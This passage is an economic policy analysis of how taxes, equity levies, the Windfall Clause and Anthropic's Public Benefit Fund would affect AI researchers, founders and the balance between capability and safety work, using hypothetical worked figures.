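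In Kleven's formula, the best tax rate on AI pay depends most on whether the work's spillovers help or harm other people. The best rate would be about 2% if each extra dollar of AI pay brought other people $2, and 78% if it cost them 50 cents.

### Leaving a well-paid job for a calling

Jones and Kleven both assume that people respond to a tax by working less at the same job. A tax can also lead them to choose a different job, and the new one may be better or worse for everyone else.

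In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) study the choice between lucrative professions and lower-paid "callings" that people find more rewarding in themselves. A tax on high incomes narrows the pay gap, so more people follow their calling. Society benefits if the callings do more good than the lucrative jobs. Their 2015 draft collects estimates of what each profession does for others.

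| Profession | Effect on other people, as a share of US income | Effect per dollar of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Research | +16.7% | +$9.28 |
| Teaching | +7.3% | +$2.28 |
| Engineering | +0.6% | +$0.15 |
| Law | −0.2% | −$0.10 |
| Finance | −1.4% | −$0.33 |

These numbers are very rough. The research figure comes from the value people place on the extra years of life they have gained from medical research, and the figures for engineers and lawyers come from comparing economic growth across countries.

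In a simplified example in the draft, the best top tax rate depends on whether taxes change people's effort or their choice of career. Talented people can work in finance or law, or earn about a fifth as much in engineering, research or teaching. If taxes changed only how hard they worked, the best top rate would be −17%, a subsidy, because the good that researchers and teachers do outweighs the harm from finance and law. The best rate would be 103% if taxes changed only which career they chose, and 24% if taxes changed both. The full model has more professions and gives a top rate of about 37%, even though it counts no benefit from redistributing money from rich to poor.

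Even the best income tax achieves little. Compared with no income tax, it raises welfare by 1.2% and the share of skilled workers in research from 5.9% to 6.2%. A direct subsidy for research raises welfare far more, by 37.3% in one version of the model and 99.5% in another. In the first version, almost 45% of skilled workers become researchers, and the subsidy is nearly four times their pay.

Those sizes shouldn't be taken literally. In the main version of the model, a bigger research subsidy is always better, which suggests that the model fails far from current conditions. The ranking of the two policies is more believable, because an income tax treats a banker and a surgeon with the same income alike.

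The best tax also depends on whether people who are good at one job would be good at the other. When Lockwood and colleagues assume that talent is more specialised, their best top tax rate falls from 37% to 12%, because someone who excels at trading might be only an average scientist. AI researchers are probably less specialised than that. Making a model more capable and testing its safety require much the same training, so many people could do either.

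An income tax can move them only if the two jobs pay differently. If career choice were the only response, the best rate in the simplified example would be

τ = (r × h + b) / (r − 1)

where r is pay in the lucrative job divided by pay in the calling, h is the harm per dollar of pay in the first and b is the benefit per dollar in the second. As r gets close to 1, the required rate rises past 100% and keeps rising. At equal pay, no rate would move anyone. A laboratory that pays its safety researchers as much as its other researchers has an r of 1. A higher income tax therefore gives nobody there a reason to change teams.

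### Researchers who don't work for the money

A safety researcher may do a great deal of good and still need no tax break, because she would do the same work anyway. Stantcheva (2021), in *The Effects of Taxes on Innovation*, gives formulas that allow for both spillovers and motives other than money. Suppose the government can tax inventors separately, gives no weight to their own enjoyment of the money, and expects the benefits of their work to rise and fall in proportion to their pay. The best rate on their labour income is then

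τ = (1 − e × b) / (1 + e)

where b is again the benefit to other people per dollar of pay. The formula has no a because the tax applies to all of an inventor's pay instead of only the part above a threshold.

A love of discovery makes e smaller. The table shows the best tax rate for inventors whose work brings other people $4 for each dollar the inventors are paid.

| Elasticity | Best rate if others get nothing | Best rate if others get $4 | Benefit at which the best rate is zero |
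|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 0% | $4 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 76% | $20 |

If inventors respond to taxes like ordinary high earners, a benefit of $4 is enough to justify not taxing them at all, but if they care little about money, the government can tax away three-quarters of their pay and lose very little of their work. The right tax rate therefore depends on how much a tax reduces the benefit, as well as on the benefit's size. Stantcheva says she knows of no direct estimate of how strongly inventors' incomes respond to taxes, and there seems to be none for safety researchers either.

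In her model, people can also value wealth for reasons besides spending it, such as prestige. She doubts that Bill Gates or Elon Musk plans to consume his whole fortune. Founders may therefore respond to a tax even if it wouldn't change how they live.

If the government can't tax inventors separately, the benefits they bring to other people hardly affect the best top income tax rate. Scientists make up about 2% of the top 1% of American earners. If they also earn 2% of that group's income, and each dollar of their pay brings other people $4 in benefits, the average benefit is 8 cents per dollar the group earns. That lowers the best top rate from 73% to 71%. Stantcheva therefore calls a general income tax a blunt tool for encouraging innovation.

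### Is capability work good for everyone else?

Most technical staff at frontier laboratories do capability work, which makes AI models more powerful. This work could do other people a great deal of good or harm.

#### The case for large benefits

Companies collect only part of the value of what they invent, and competition between laboratories leaves more of that value to customers. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of reasons and methods for taxing AI, Faivre and Cen (2026) see substantial promise in science, productivity and healthcare. AI may also speed up the discovery of other ideas, which would strengthen Jones's argument against high top taxes. *The AI Dilemma*, a summary for non-economists of another paper by Jones, cites a 2021 estimate of a 30% chance that growth will exceed 30% a year for at least a decade before 2100.

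Even a modest effect of AI work on economic output would be large compared with AI salaries. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If a year of capability work made it permanently 0.1% bigger, the gain would be $30 billion a year. If the researchers responsible earned $10 billion that year, including stock, other people would receive many times that amount within a decade. A tax that delayed the work would also delay any medical advances that came from it, and some patients would die in the meantime.

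#### The case for large harms

A more powerful model could help someone design a lethal virus, or could act in ways its makers can't control. Researchers' pay doesn't fall when they add to these risks, because nobody charges a laboratory for a disaster that hasn't happened.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts a price on the danger using the value American policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. If a year of capability work raised everyone's risk of death by one in 100,000, the cost to Americans would be $34 billion, or $3.40 for each dollar of pay in the example above. Counting people in other countries and future generations would raise the total.

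In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity would be worthwhile, even if future generations counted for nothing. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after a slang term for the probability that AI destroys humanity, similarly concludes that a government that cares about the future would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even an almost negligible long-run risk of extinction.

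Some harms are already visible. Faivre and Cen describe higher electricity bills near data centres and artists who compete with models trained on their work. These harms are easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, but they are much smaller than those in Jones's calculation.

#### Weighing the two

Jones has argued both that taxing top incomes can deprive society of valuable ideas and that AI justifies heavy spending on safety. These views are compatible, because the argument about taxes concerns ideas that help people, while safety spending is meant for ideas that might kill them. They are hard to apply together, though, when a single advance in AI may both help people and put their lives at risk.

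Slowing capability work mostly postpones its benefits, while a catastrophe could be permanent, which is a good reason to give the risk extra weight. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends Jones's model by letting society pause the release of advanced AI for safety work, or grow in other ways, and finds a weaker case for accepting high levels of risk.

But a tax on researchers' pay might not reduce the risk much. In a race between companies, which models of the Windfall Clause are meant to describe, a rival may soon make any advance that one researcher doesn't. Her work then brings the advance forward by perhaps a few months, so the benefits and harms of her work are both smaller than the averages above suggest. If the rival is more careless than her company, discouraging her could increase the danger.

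We don't know whether capability work helps or harms the rest of society on balance. Each dollar of pay could bring others several dollars of benefit or harm, and nobody can estimate a risk of one in 100,000 well enough to tell which. The benefit to others is much clearer for safety work. Most of it goes to people who don't pay for the work, so society is worse off if it loses that work, whether capability work is helpful or harmful.

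### One tax rate for opposite effects

A hypothetical laboratory spends 90% of its payroll on capability work and 10% on safety work. For each dollar of pay, safety work brings other people $4, while capability work either costs them 50 cents or brings them 50 cents. Everyone has an elasticity of 0.25. Stantcheva's formula for a separately taxed group then gives the best tax rates.

| Who pays the rate | If capability work does harm | If capability work does good |
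|---|---|---|
| Capability researchers only | 90% | 70% |
| Safety researchers only | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone at the laboratory | 81% | 63% |

If capability work does harm, that harm and the benefit from safety work nearly cancel out, leaving an average loss of only 5 cents per dollar across the whole payroll. The best single rate is therefore 81%, almost the same as the 80% that the formula would give if nobody's work affected anyone else. But 81% is too low for capability researchers, whose best rate is 90%, and far too high for safety researchers, whose best rate is 0%.

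The best rate for safety researchers is the same in both columns. People who disagree about capability work could therefore agree to tax safety researchers less, or to subsidise them, as long as a tax would reduce safety work. If safety researchers care enough about the work that their elasticity is only 0.05, their best rate is 76% and a single rate would do little harm. The rates are less exact than they look because they rest on hypothetical numbers, but the gap between the two groups would remain under many other assumptions.

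The same problem arises with a smaller tax rise. Suppose the laboratory has 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, and their tax rate rises from 53% to 63%. With an elasticity of 0.25, society loses about 6% of each group's work, equal to the work of 54 capability researchers and 6 safety researchers. If each capability researcher does $1 million of harm a year and each safety researcher does $5 million of good, the tax rise prevents $54 million of harm and $30 million of good a year. Exempting the safety researchers would preserve the $30 million of good, whether capability work is harmful or beneficial.

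A tax corrects a harm well when it falls on the activity that causes it. Faivre and Cen give the example of data centres, where a tax on electricity encourages companies to use less of it and a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to make their demand more predictable. A researcher's pay is a poor measure of how dangerous their work is. Of two researchers with the same salary and stock, one may be improving a biology model while the other is working on a way to stop people from misusing it.

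A levy on AI pay alone would discourage harmful capability work more than a general income tax does, but it would also give safety researchers at the same company the same reason to leave the field.

### When one person does both

Many researchers can't say which of the two groups they belong to. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to produce harmful ones, and also more useful and easier to sell. A test that finds a weakness in a model's reasoning can help the company contain the model or improve it.

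Suppose a researcher spends half her time on each kind of work, with the same effects as in the harmful case above. On average, her work brings other people $1.75 per dollar of pay, and the formula gives a best rate of 45%. But that average is right only if a tax would make her cut both kinds of work equally, and it may not.

If a researcher who works less because of the tax chooses her own projects and cares about safety, she will probably cut capability work first, and the tax will do more good than the average suggests. If her manager chooses, safety work may be cut first because it brings in less revenue, and the tax then does harm. The tax's effect on society could therefore depend more on who controls her time than on the tax rate.

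The effect of a tax increase also depends on which work earns her a bonus. Suppose she gets $200,000 for helping to release a more capable model and nothing extra for safety research, which she does because she thinks it is important. At a 53% tax rate she keeps $94,000 of the bonus, and at 63% she keeps $74,000. The higher rate reduces her reward for capability work but leaves her reason for doing safety research unchanged. She may therefore spend more of her time on safety without changing jobs, much as people in the model by Lockwood and colleagues move towards a calling. If the company paid bonuses for safety results instead, the same tax increase would push her towards capability work.

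The model by Lockwood and colleagues treats everything a profession produces as equally good or bad. They suggest that the largest gains might come from changing what people do within a profession. In finance, for example, they contrast high-speed trading, which the market may oversupply, with spotting large bubbles early, which it may undersupply. They doubt that a uniform income tax, or even one with a different rate for each profession, could cause such a shift.

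They also warn that people may report income from one profession as income from another. That would be particularly easy at an AI laboratory. If safety researchers paid a lower tax rate, a researcher who splits her time between safety and other work would want to describe all of it as safety work. Her employer would have good reason to agree, since the tax break would let it pay her less.

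## How much would each proposal take from AI researchers and founders?

A levy on an AI company affects its researchers through the share price, not through a deduction from their pay. Its effect on a researcher's next year at work depends mostly on whether the company had already granted her the shares when the price fell.

A hypothetical researcher at a listed laboratory owns $10 million of vested shares. Earlier grants will bring her another $2 million in shares in each of the next two years, and the company plans to give her a new grant worth $1 million. If the government then takes half of the company in new shares, and the price falls from $100 to $50, her vested shares will be worth $5 million. Her earlier grants promised a fixed number of shares, so they will bring her $1 million a year instead of $2 million. But the company sets new grants in dollars, so her new grant will still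 be worth $1 million and will contain 20,000 shares instead of 10,000.

The extra shares preserve the value of new grants by diluting existing shareholders. Existing shareholders also bear the cost of any levy that investors can foresee, because the share price falls when investors learn of it, and people who receive shares later get them at the lower price.

Existing unvested grants are the most exposed to a levy, because they are pay for future work and the company has already fixed the number of shares. Anthropic's unvested stock units were worth about $85 billion at the listing price. To restore their value after a 50% levy, the company would have to issue another $43 billion of stock, about 6% of what private owners would have left.

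### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits on a scale that no company has yet reached. The rough threshold is annual profit equal to 1% of the world's economic output, now about $1.2 trillion. Unlike OpenAI's old cap, which depended on how much each investor had put in, the donation would depend only on the company's profits, so it would reduce the value of early and late employees' shares by the same fraction.

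A company that signs pays nothing until it earns windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors can legally sign because the expected cost is low and the company could gain better relations with its staff, customers and governments.

The expected cost may be higher, because much of an AI company's share price can come from a small chance of enormous profits. Suppose a company will be worth $30 trillion if it earns $3 trillion a year, and $1 trillion otherwise. It promises to donate half of all profit above the threshold, so in the good case it gives away $0.9 trillion a year, or 30% of its profit. If investors put the chance of the good case at 2%, signing reduces the company's value today from $1.58 trillion to $1.40 trillion, a fall of 11%. The researcher loses $1.1 million on paper, even though the company may never donate anything. If the chance is 0.1%, she loses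 about $90,000.

#### Would staff and investors avoid a company that signs?

A rival that hasn't signed can offer shares without that promise, so investors and staff paid in shares might prefer the rival. The signing company's lower share price partly offsets this disadvantage. In the 2% case, $1 million buys 13% more shares in the company after it signs, and a recruit who agrees with the market's odds is no worse off joining it. The existing owners bear the cost, because they must give up more of the company to raise the same money or hire the same person.

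But people who join AI laboratories may think enormous success is more likely than investors do. Suppose a candidate puts the chance at 10% and investors put it at 2%. To her, a $1 million stock grant is worth $2.47 million at a company that hasn't signed and $2.14 million at one that has. The company that signed would have to offer her about $1.15 million of stock to match the other's grant. This disadvantage in hiring is largest with people who believe most strongly in what they are building.

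O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could pay its donations in shares instead of cash, which would let it raise new money on terms that rank ahead of the donations. This wouldn't help the owners much, because they would lose the same amount whether the company donated $1 billion of shares or sold those shares and donated the cash. Exempting new shares from the clause would protect new investors, but it would also let the company avoid much of its obligation by issuing more shares. If 100 shares are subject to the clause and the company later issues 300 that aren't, the clause covers only a quarter of its profits.

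#### Safer racing, or faster?

The clause could also change how carefully companies work. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack modelled a race to build transformative AI and found that companies would often gain by signing up to the clause, and would sign up more readily when the race was more dangerous.

For example, a company might consider skipping a safety test. Skipping it raises the chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by ten percentage points, which is worth $100 billion on average. It also adds a 3% chance of an accident that would cost the company $2 trillion, or $60 billion on average. The company therefore skips the test. If it had promised to give away half of the prize, skipping the test would gain it only $50 billion on average, so it would run the test.

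The calculation changes if the chief executive chooses where the donations go. The gain from skipping the test is then

Δp × B × (1 − s + s × v)

where Δp is the increase in the chance of winning, B is the prize, s is the share the company gives away and v is what a donated dollar is worth to the chief executive compared with one the company keeps. In the example, he skips the test whenever v is above 0.2. Someone who already has billions may care more about directing a vast fund than about getting richer. If v is 1.5, the gain is $125 billion, and the clause makes him race harder than he would have without it.

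O'Keefe and colleagues want a separate body, protected from improper influence, to hand out the money. This lowers v, but not to zero, because a chief executive may value the donations whoever controls them. Founders' personal pledges have the same problem, since a founder who plans to give away 80% of a fortune can still want it to be as large as possible.

### Senator Sanders's 50% levy

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would impose an equity levy, a tax that a company pays in its own shares. The levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue, including revenue from data centres, AI chips and advanced robots. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, expects it to cover Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

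#### Half or two thirds?

Sanders's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the tax as 50% of all outstanding equity, which could mean that a company must issue new shares equal to 50% of its existing ones. A company with 100 shares would then issue 50 more, and the existing holders would keep 100 of the 150 shares, or two thirds.

The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50% of all the company's outstanding shares immediately after the payment. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 new ones, leaving existing holders with half of the company. *An End to AI Competition*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, makes the same calculation.

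The levy would cut the researcher's $10 million in shares to $5 million. It would take about $10 billion from each Anthropic founder at the listing price, ten times what California's Proposition 40 would have taken. If the researcher's shares are nearly all taxable gain, she would keep $6.3 million after selling them in California without the levy, and $3.15 million with it. So $3.15 million of the $5 million levy would come from her, and the other $1.85 million from income tax that the federal and state governments would otherwise collect.

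People with options can lose more than half of their gains. The average strike price of Anthropic's outstanding options is about $2.93, and the gain on an option at that price would fall by 52%, from about $80 to $39. An option with a $60 strike price would go from a $23 gain to nothing, unless the company lowered the strike price. Recent recruits usually have the highest strike prices and therefore the smallest gains, and the levy could take the largest percentage of those gains.

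Google DeepMind's staff would lose a smaller fraction, because large companies would have to separate out their AI business and the levy would apply only to that. If AI made up 40% of the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, a DeepMind researcher would lose 20% of the value of their Alphabet shares.

#### A one-time tax that recurs

Sanders called the levy a "one-time" tax, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, but that is true only of shares that exist on the day of the levy. Whenever a company issues new shares later, it must give the Treasury one new share for each. This rule covers shares for staff, including stock units granted before the levy that vest after it.

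This makes a dollar of pay in shares cost existing private shareholders twice as much as a dollar in cash. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 after the levy, with the Treasury and private holders each owning $500. If it pays an employee $10 in cash, the company is worth $990, and private holders bear half of the cost, or $5. If it pays her $10 in new shares, the Treasury receives matching shares and still has $500, so the earlier private holders are left with $490, a loss of $10.

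Companies would therefore have a strong reason to pay more in cash. They could still use pay to keep people, because a cash bonus can vest over four years just as stock does. But a cash bonus doesn't grow when the company succeeds, so it is much less attractive to people who expect the company to succeed. The switch would be hardest for a young laboratory that needs all its cash for chips.

#### What if staff expect another levy?

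New grants at the post-levy price keep their dollar value only if the people who receive them trust the government to stop there. Suppose the researcher sees a 20% chance of another 50% levy before her next grant vests. On average she expects to lose

0.20 × 0.50 = 10%

of the grant, so the fear acts like a 10% tax. After California's taxes, her expected share of the next dollar falls from 47 cents to about 42. At an elasticity of 0.25 she would produce less than 3% less, and at 1.09, the estimate for American inventors in companies, 11% less. If nearly all her wealth is in the company's shares and her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of 13%.

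If investors have the same fear, though, the share price will be about 10% lower, so a $1 million grant will contain 11% more shares. The 10% tax then falls on shares the company has already promised. New recruits bear it only if they are more worried than investors, or if a private company uses an out-of-date valuation to set the size of its grants.

#### Founders who haven't started yet

For anyone who starts an AI company after the bill passes, the levy would act as a permanent 50% tax, taking half of the company once its AI revenue passed $200 million a year. If these founders respond as strongly as Norway's professors did when they lost most of the income from their inventions, the number of AI start-ups would fall by about 35%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because most start-ups never reach $200 million in revenue and many founders don't plan to. The threshold also gives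 a company with $190 million in AI revenue a good reason to stop growing.

Early employees are in a similar position. Investors would expect the levy and pay less for a start-up's shares from the beginning, so a grant of a given dollar value would include more shares. Nobody would compensate the founders, whose stake comes from their own work.

#### Control and the right to sell

A seven-person commission would vote the government's shares and appoint representatives to each company's board, where they could favour public safety or workers' welfare over the owners' profits. The Treasury would receive half of each class of shares, probably including the Anthropic founders' special voting share. American Action Forum expects political control to slow innovation. If investors agreed and cut the company's valuation by another 20%, the researcher's $10 million would fall to $4 million.

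A safety researcher might welcome the government as a half-owner because it has a duty to protect the public. But Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government also regulates these companies and buys from them, as Leddy reports. If it owned half of a lab, it would lose money whenever it delayed one of the lab's products.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would pay Americans more than $1,000 each in its first year, from a 5% annual payout. Payouts can't require the fund to sell its shares, and Axios notes that the bill doesn't explain where else the money would come from. Dividends are the most likely source, and a company that pays them to the Treasury would normally pay its other shareholders too. At 5%, the researcher would receive $250,000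 a year in cash on her remaining $5 million, and Anthropic would have to pay out about $70 billion a year. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's contracts already require it to pay roughly that much in the year from September 30, 2026.

#### Could anyone avoid it by moving?

A researcher can't avoid the levy by moving to Texas or London, because the company pays it wherever its shareholders live. The bill also makes it hard for an American company to avoid the levy by merging with a foreign one. In most cases the merged company would still count as American if the American company's old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it kept a significant business there.

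These rules don't stop somebody from starting a laboratory abroad. A 50% levy on future American companies could matter a good deal to a founder choosing between San Francisco and London. It would matter much less to a foreign researcher looking for a job, since a new grant in San Francisco would keep its dollar value.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. But President Donald Trump has also proposed taking shares in AI companies, without saying how large a stake (Fortune, 2026). If the government took 10% in new shares, the researcher would lose $1 million instead of $5 million.

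### Taxes on AI use

Three House Democrats proposed a different tax in the summer of 2026. AI companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens (small pieces of text) that their models read and write, or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. He called it a reasonable solution, though against his own economic interest.

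A 3% tax on revenue can take much more than 3% from shareholders. If t is the tax rate, p is the share of it that the company passes on to customers, and m is profit as a share of revenue, profit falls by

t × (1 − p) / m

Suppose the company eventually makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. If it can't raise its prices, the tax cuts that to 17 cents, so profit and the share price fall by 15%, and the researcher loses $1.5 million. If customers pay two thirds of the tax through higher prices, they fall by 5% and she loses $500,000. Strong competition makes it harder for one company to raise its prices, but its taxed rivals face the same cost, so customers would probably pay a good part of the tax.

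Her future pay would change less. If her work adds $3 million a year to revenue, the tax would leave $2.91 million, and the most her employer can afford to pay her would fall by 3%. A 3% pay cut would reduce her output by about 3%, even at the high elasticity of 1.09. Unlike a tax on profits, a revenue tax applies even when a company is losing money, so it falls hardest on laboratories that still spend more than they earn.

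Other proposals would tax the computing behind AI. Senator Ron Wyden wants a new tax connected with data centres, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tax based partly on the energy they use. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. A tax on computing lowers the share price, as a tax on revenue does. A laboratory could also respond by rationing chips. Its researchers could then run fewer experiments, and it would lose some of its advantage over smaller employers.

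### Taxes on profits above a normal return

A tax on excess profits exempts an ordinary return on the money investors put in. Suppose investors have put $100 billion into a company and could have earned 8% elsewhere. The first $8 billion of annual profit is free of this tax. If the company makes $30 billion, a 50% tax on the other $22 billion comes to $11 billion. If investors expect this to continue, the share price falls by about 37%, and the researcher's $10 million becomes $6.3 million.

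Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, say that taxing a true windfall doesn't deter the investment behind it. An investment that only just earns 8% pays no extra tax, so it is still worth making. Hiring decisions don't change either, because the company subtracts wages before calculating its profit. If a researcher costs $2 million and brings in $3 million, the company still gains by hiring her, though it keeps $500,000 of the difference instead of $1 million.

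This is true for risky investments only if the government shares losses as well as gains. Suppose a $10 billion project has an even chance of returning $24 billion or nothing after one year.

| | Payoff if it succeeds | Payoff if it fails | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $24 billion | nothing | 20% |
| 50% tax on profit above 8% | $17.4 billion | nothing | −13% |
| The same tax, with a 50% refund on any shortfall below 8% | $17.4 billion | $5.4 billion | 14% |

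With the refund, the average return is 14%, still above the 8% that investors could get elsewhere. Without it, nobody would fund the project. But a government taxing AI windfalls would find it hard to pay refunds to failed AI companies. A large company could deduct its losses from other profits, which a start-up couldn't do.

The tax also treats the return on a founder's work as a windfall. Suppose two people invest $1 million in a company and work there for five years at low pay, and the company makes them $1 billion. The tax exempts a normal return on the $1 million but nothing for the five years of work, so it takes close to half of what they made. For future founders, the tax is much like Sanders's levy.

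### Is there too little to tax, and is it too easy to move?

Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, doubt that any of these taxes would raise much. A tax on the computing power used to train AI models discourages training and raises less as training becomes more efficient. A tax on tokens spreads through the economy because so many businesses use AI. Windfall profits are hard to tax under the present system, and serious revenue from them may be years away.

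A 3% tax on $100 billion of AI revenue raises $3 billion, which is little compared with the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year. But a tax that small can still take $1.5 million from one researcher, because a few thousand people own so much of the AI companies. The objection that the tax raises too little doesn't apply to an equity levy, which takes a share of profits that the companies may not earn for decades.

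How easily a company can avoid a tax by moving depends on what the government taxes. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on electricity or water could lead companies to move their computing to places with lower taxes, including other countries. Profits are even easier to move, since a company can assign the rights to a model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. The government loses revenue in both cases, but the researchers can keep working where they are.

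A tax on sales to American customers is harder to avoid because moving the laboratory abroad doesn't change where its customers are. State corporate taxes based only on local sales likewise had no effect on where star scientists lived.

Gordon and Patel would prefer to tax income from capital more heavily in general, such as by raising rates on capital gains and ending the tax exemption for inherited gains. These changes would mostly affect founders. A founder who sells $1 billion of shares would pay another $100 million if the rate on gains rose by ten points. The researcher would pay more only on any rise in the price of her shares after she receives them.

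### What the companies have proposed

OpenAI has called for a public wealth fund that gives every American a stake in AI's growth, and Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Sanders's bill cites both proposals as support. Osmonbekov reports that Sam Altman met Sanders in June 2026 and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies.

How much such a fund would cost staff depends on how it acquired its shares. In 2021 Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, which would be funded partly by an annual 2.5% tax on the value of large companies, payable in shares. A recent OpenAI policy paper revived the idea, according to Faivre and Cen.

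A 2.5% levy is much smaller than a 50% one, but it recurs every year. Suppose a company's payments to shareholders grow by 3% a year and investors want a return of 8%. The shares are worth 20 times this year's payment, because 1 / (0.08 − 0.03) is 20. If the levy dilutes shareholders by 2.5% a year, growth per share falls to about 0.5%, and the shares are worth only 13.3 times the payment. If investors believed the tax was permanent, the share price would fall by a third as soon as the tax became certain, and the researcher would lose about $3.3 million. New grants would again keep their dollar value.

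### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic also committed 5% of its own shares to a new Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published a month before the listing. The money might go to non-profits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The fund received 846,840,960 shares, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the company's filing. At the listing price, they were worth about $70 billion, roughly a tenth of what Sanders's bill would take from Anthropic.

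So far the fund has taken nothing from anyone. Anthropic owns the fund, so the fund's shares are the company's own and don't count as outstanding in its accounts. Other shareholders bear the cost when the fund gives shares away or sells them and spends the proceeds. If it disposed of all its shares, the researcher would lose up to $500,000 of her $10 million. She would lose no influence over the company because, as Zinner explains, the fund's shares carry no vote on general matters.

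Anthropic's board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price of $83. The first milestone is therefore $124.50, and the shares touched $124.17 on December 4. But the price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, which can't happen before about mid-April 2027.

These additions work like a small tax on gains. If the researcher's holding rises from $10 million to $15 million, a 2% addition costs her about $300,000, or 6% of the gain. She pays only if the shares have risen and stayed up, so she seems unlikely to quit over it. The board can decide to add nothing, and it decides where the money goes until it approves another arrangement, so a government couldn't depend on such a promise for reliable revenue.

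New recruits know about the fund and get their shares at a price that allows for it, so their pay doesn't change. Some may prefer a company that gives away 5% of its equity, particularly if part of the money goes to safety research.

### The proposals side by side

The table applies each proposal to the researcher's $10 million of vested shares and to her new $1 million grant. Her old unvested grants would lose the same percentage as her vested shares.

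| Proposal | Past wealth: $10 million of vested shares | Future pay: a new $1 million grant | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, at half of profits above the threshold | Loses $90,000 if the chance of a windfall is 0.1%, $1.1 million if it is 2% | Unchanged, but worth less to people who are more optimistic than investors | Some may prefer a company that hasn't signed, in any country |
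| Sanders's 50% levy | Loses $5 million | Unchanged, or about $900,000 if she alone sees a 20% chance of another levy | Moving doesn't help staff, but future founders may start abroad |
| Annual 2.5% levy in shares | Loses about $3.3 million | Unchanged | Moving doesn't help staff, but future founders may start abroad |
| 3% tax on AI revenue | Loses $500,000 to $1.5 million | Up to 3% smaller | Little reason to move if the tax covers sales to American customers |
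| 50% tax on profits above a normal return | Loses $3.7 million | Little change for employees, but close to a 50% tax on future founders' work | Companies may move profits abroad and leave researchers where they are |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Loses up to $500,000, plus about 6% of large later gains | Unchanged | No reason to move |

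## How can AI gains be shared without driving away safety researchers?

A government that wants to keep safety researchers at work should prefer taxes that spare the value of new grants, as most of the proposals do. But these taxes lose this advantage if staff expect them to be repeated, and they raise less money if founders can leave or move profits before the tax takes effect.

### Taxing the company

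A company deducts wages from its taxable profit, so a profit tax makes a safety team cheaper for the owners. At a 50% rate, a researcher who costs $1 million and brings in no revenue lowers the tax bill by $500,000, so the owners bear only half her cost. The company gets this saving only once it makes enough profit to owe the tax. A higher tax on her income has the opposite effect if the laboratory has to pay her more to keep her.

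*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes a profit tax that doesn't require anyone to estimate a normal return. The company deducts each investment in full in the year it makes it, but can't deduct interest. With a 50% tax, a $10 billion investment immediately saves the company $5 billion in tax. If the investment later returns $24 billion, the government takes $12 billion. The owners have put in a net $5 billion and received $12 billion, or 2.4 times their money, which is the same multiple they would have earned without the tax.

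A tax on AI windfall profits, like any tax on excess profits, deters risky projects unless the government also shares the losses. The usual abuse is to turn profit into a deductible cost, as a laboratory could do by overpaying a sister company in a low-tax country for computing.

### High thresholds

AI fortunes are so unequal that a tax with a high threshold can exempt most staff and still raise a lot. At Anthropic's listing price, a 10% tax on everything staff and founders held would have raised about $37 billion. If each person's first $100 million were exempt, the seven founders alone would still have owed $13.9 billion. About 600 employees would also have paid, on Hill's estimate, and roughly nine in ten would have paid nothing.

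The exempt group would include most recent hires, but perhaps not the most experienced safety researchers, many of whom probably joined early.

A threshold on annual income can also treat people with the same total pay very differently. When a private company goes public, it may deliver several years' worth of stock units at once. A researcher who receives $4 million this way has $3 million above a $1 million threshold, while one at a public company who gets $1 million in each of four years has nothing above it. Averaging income over several years would fix this. A threshold on wealth needs a different safeguard, because founders can get under it by giving shares to relatives and trusts.

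### Surprise or fixed rules?

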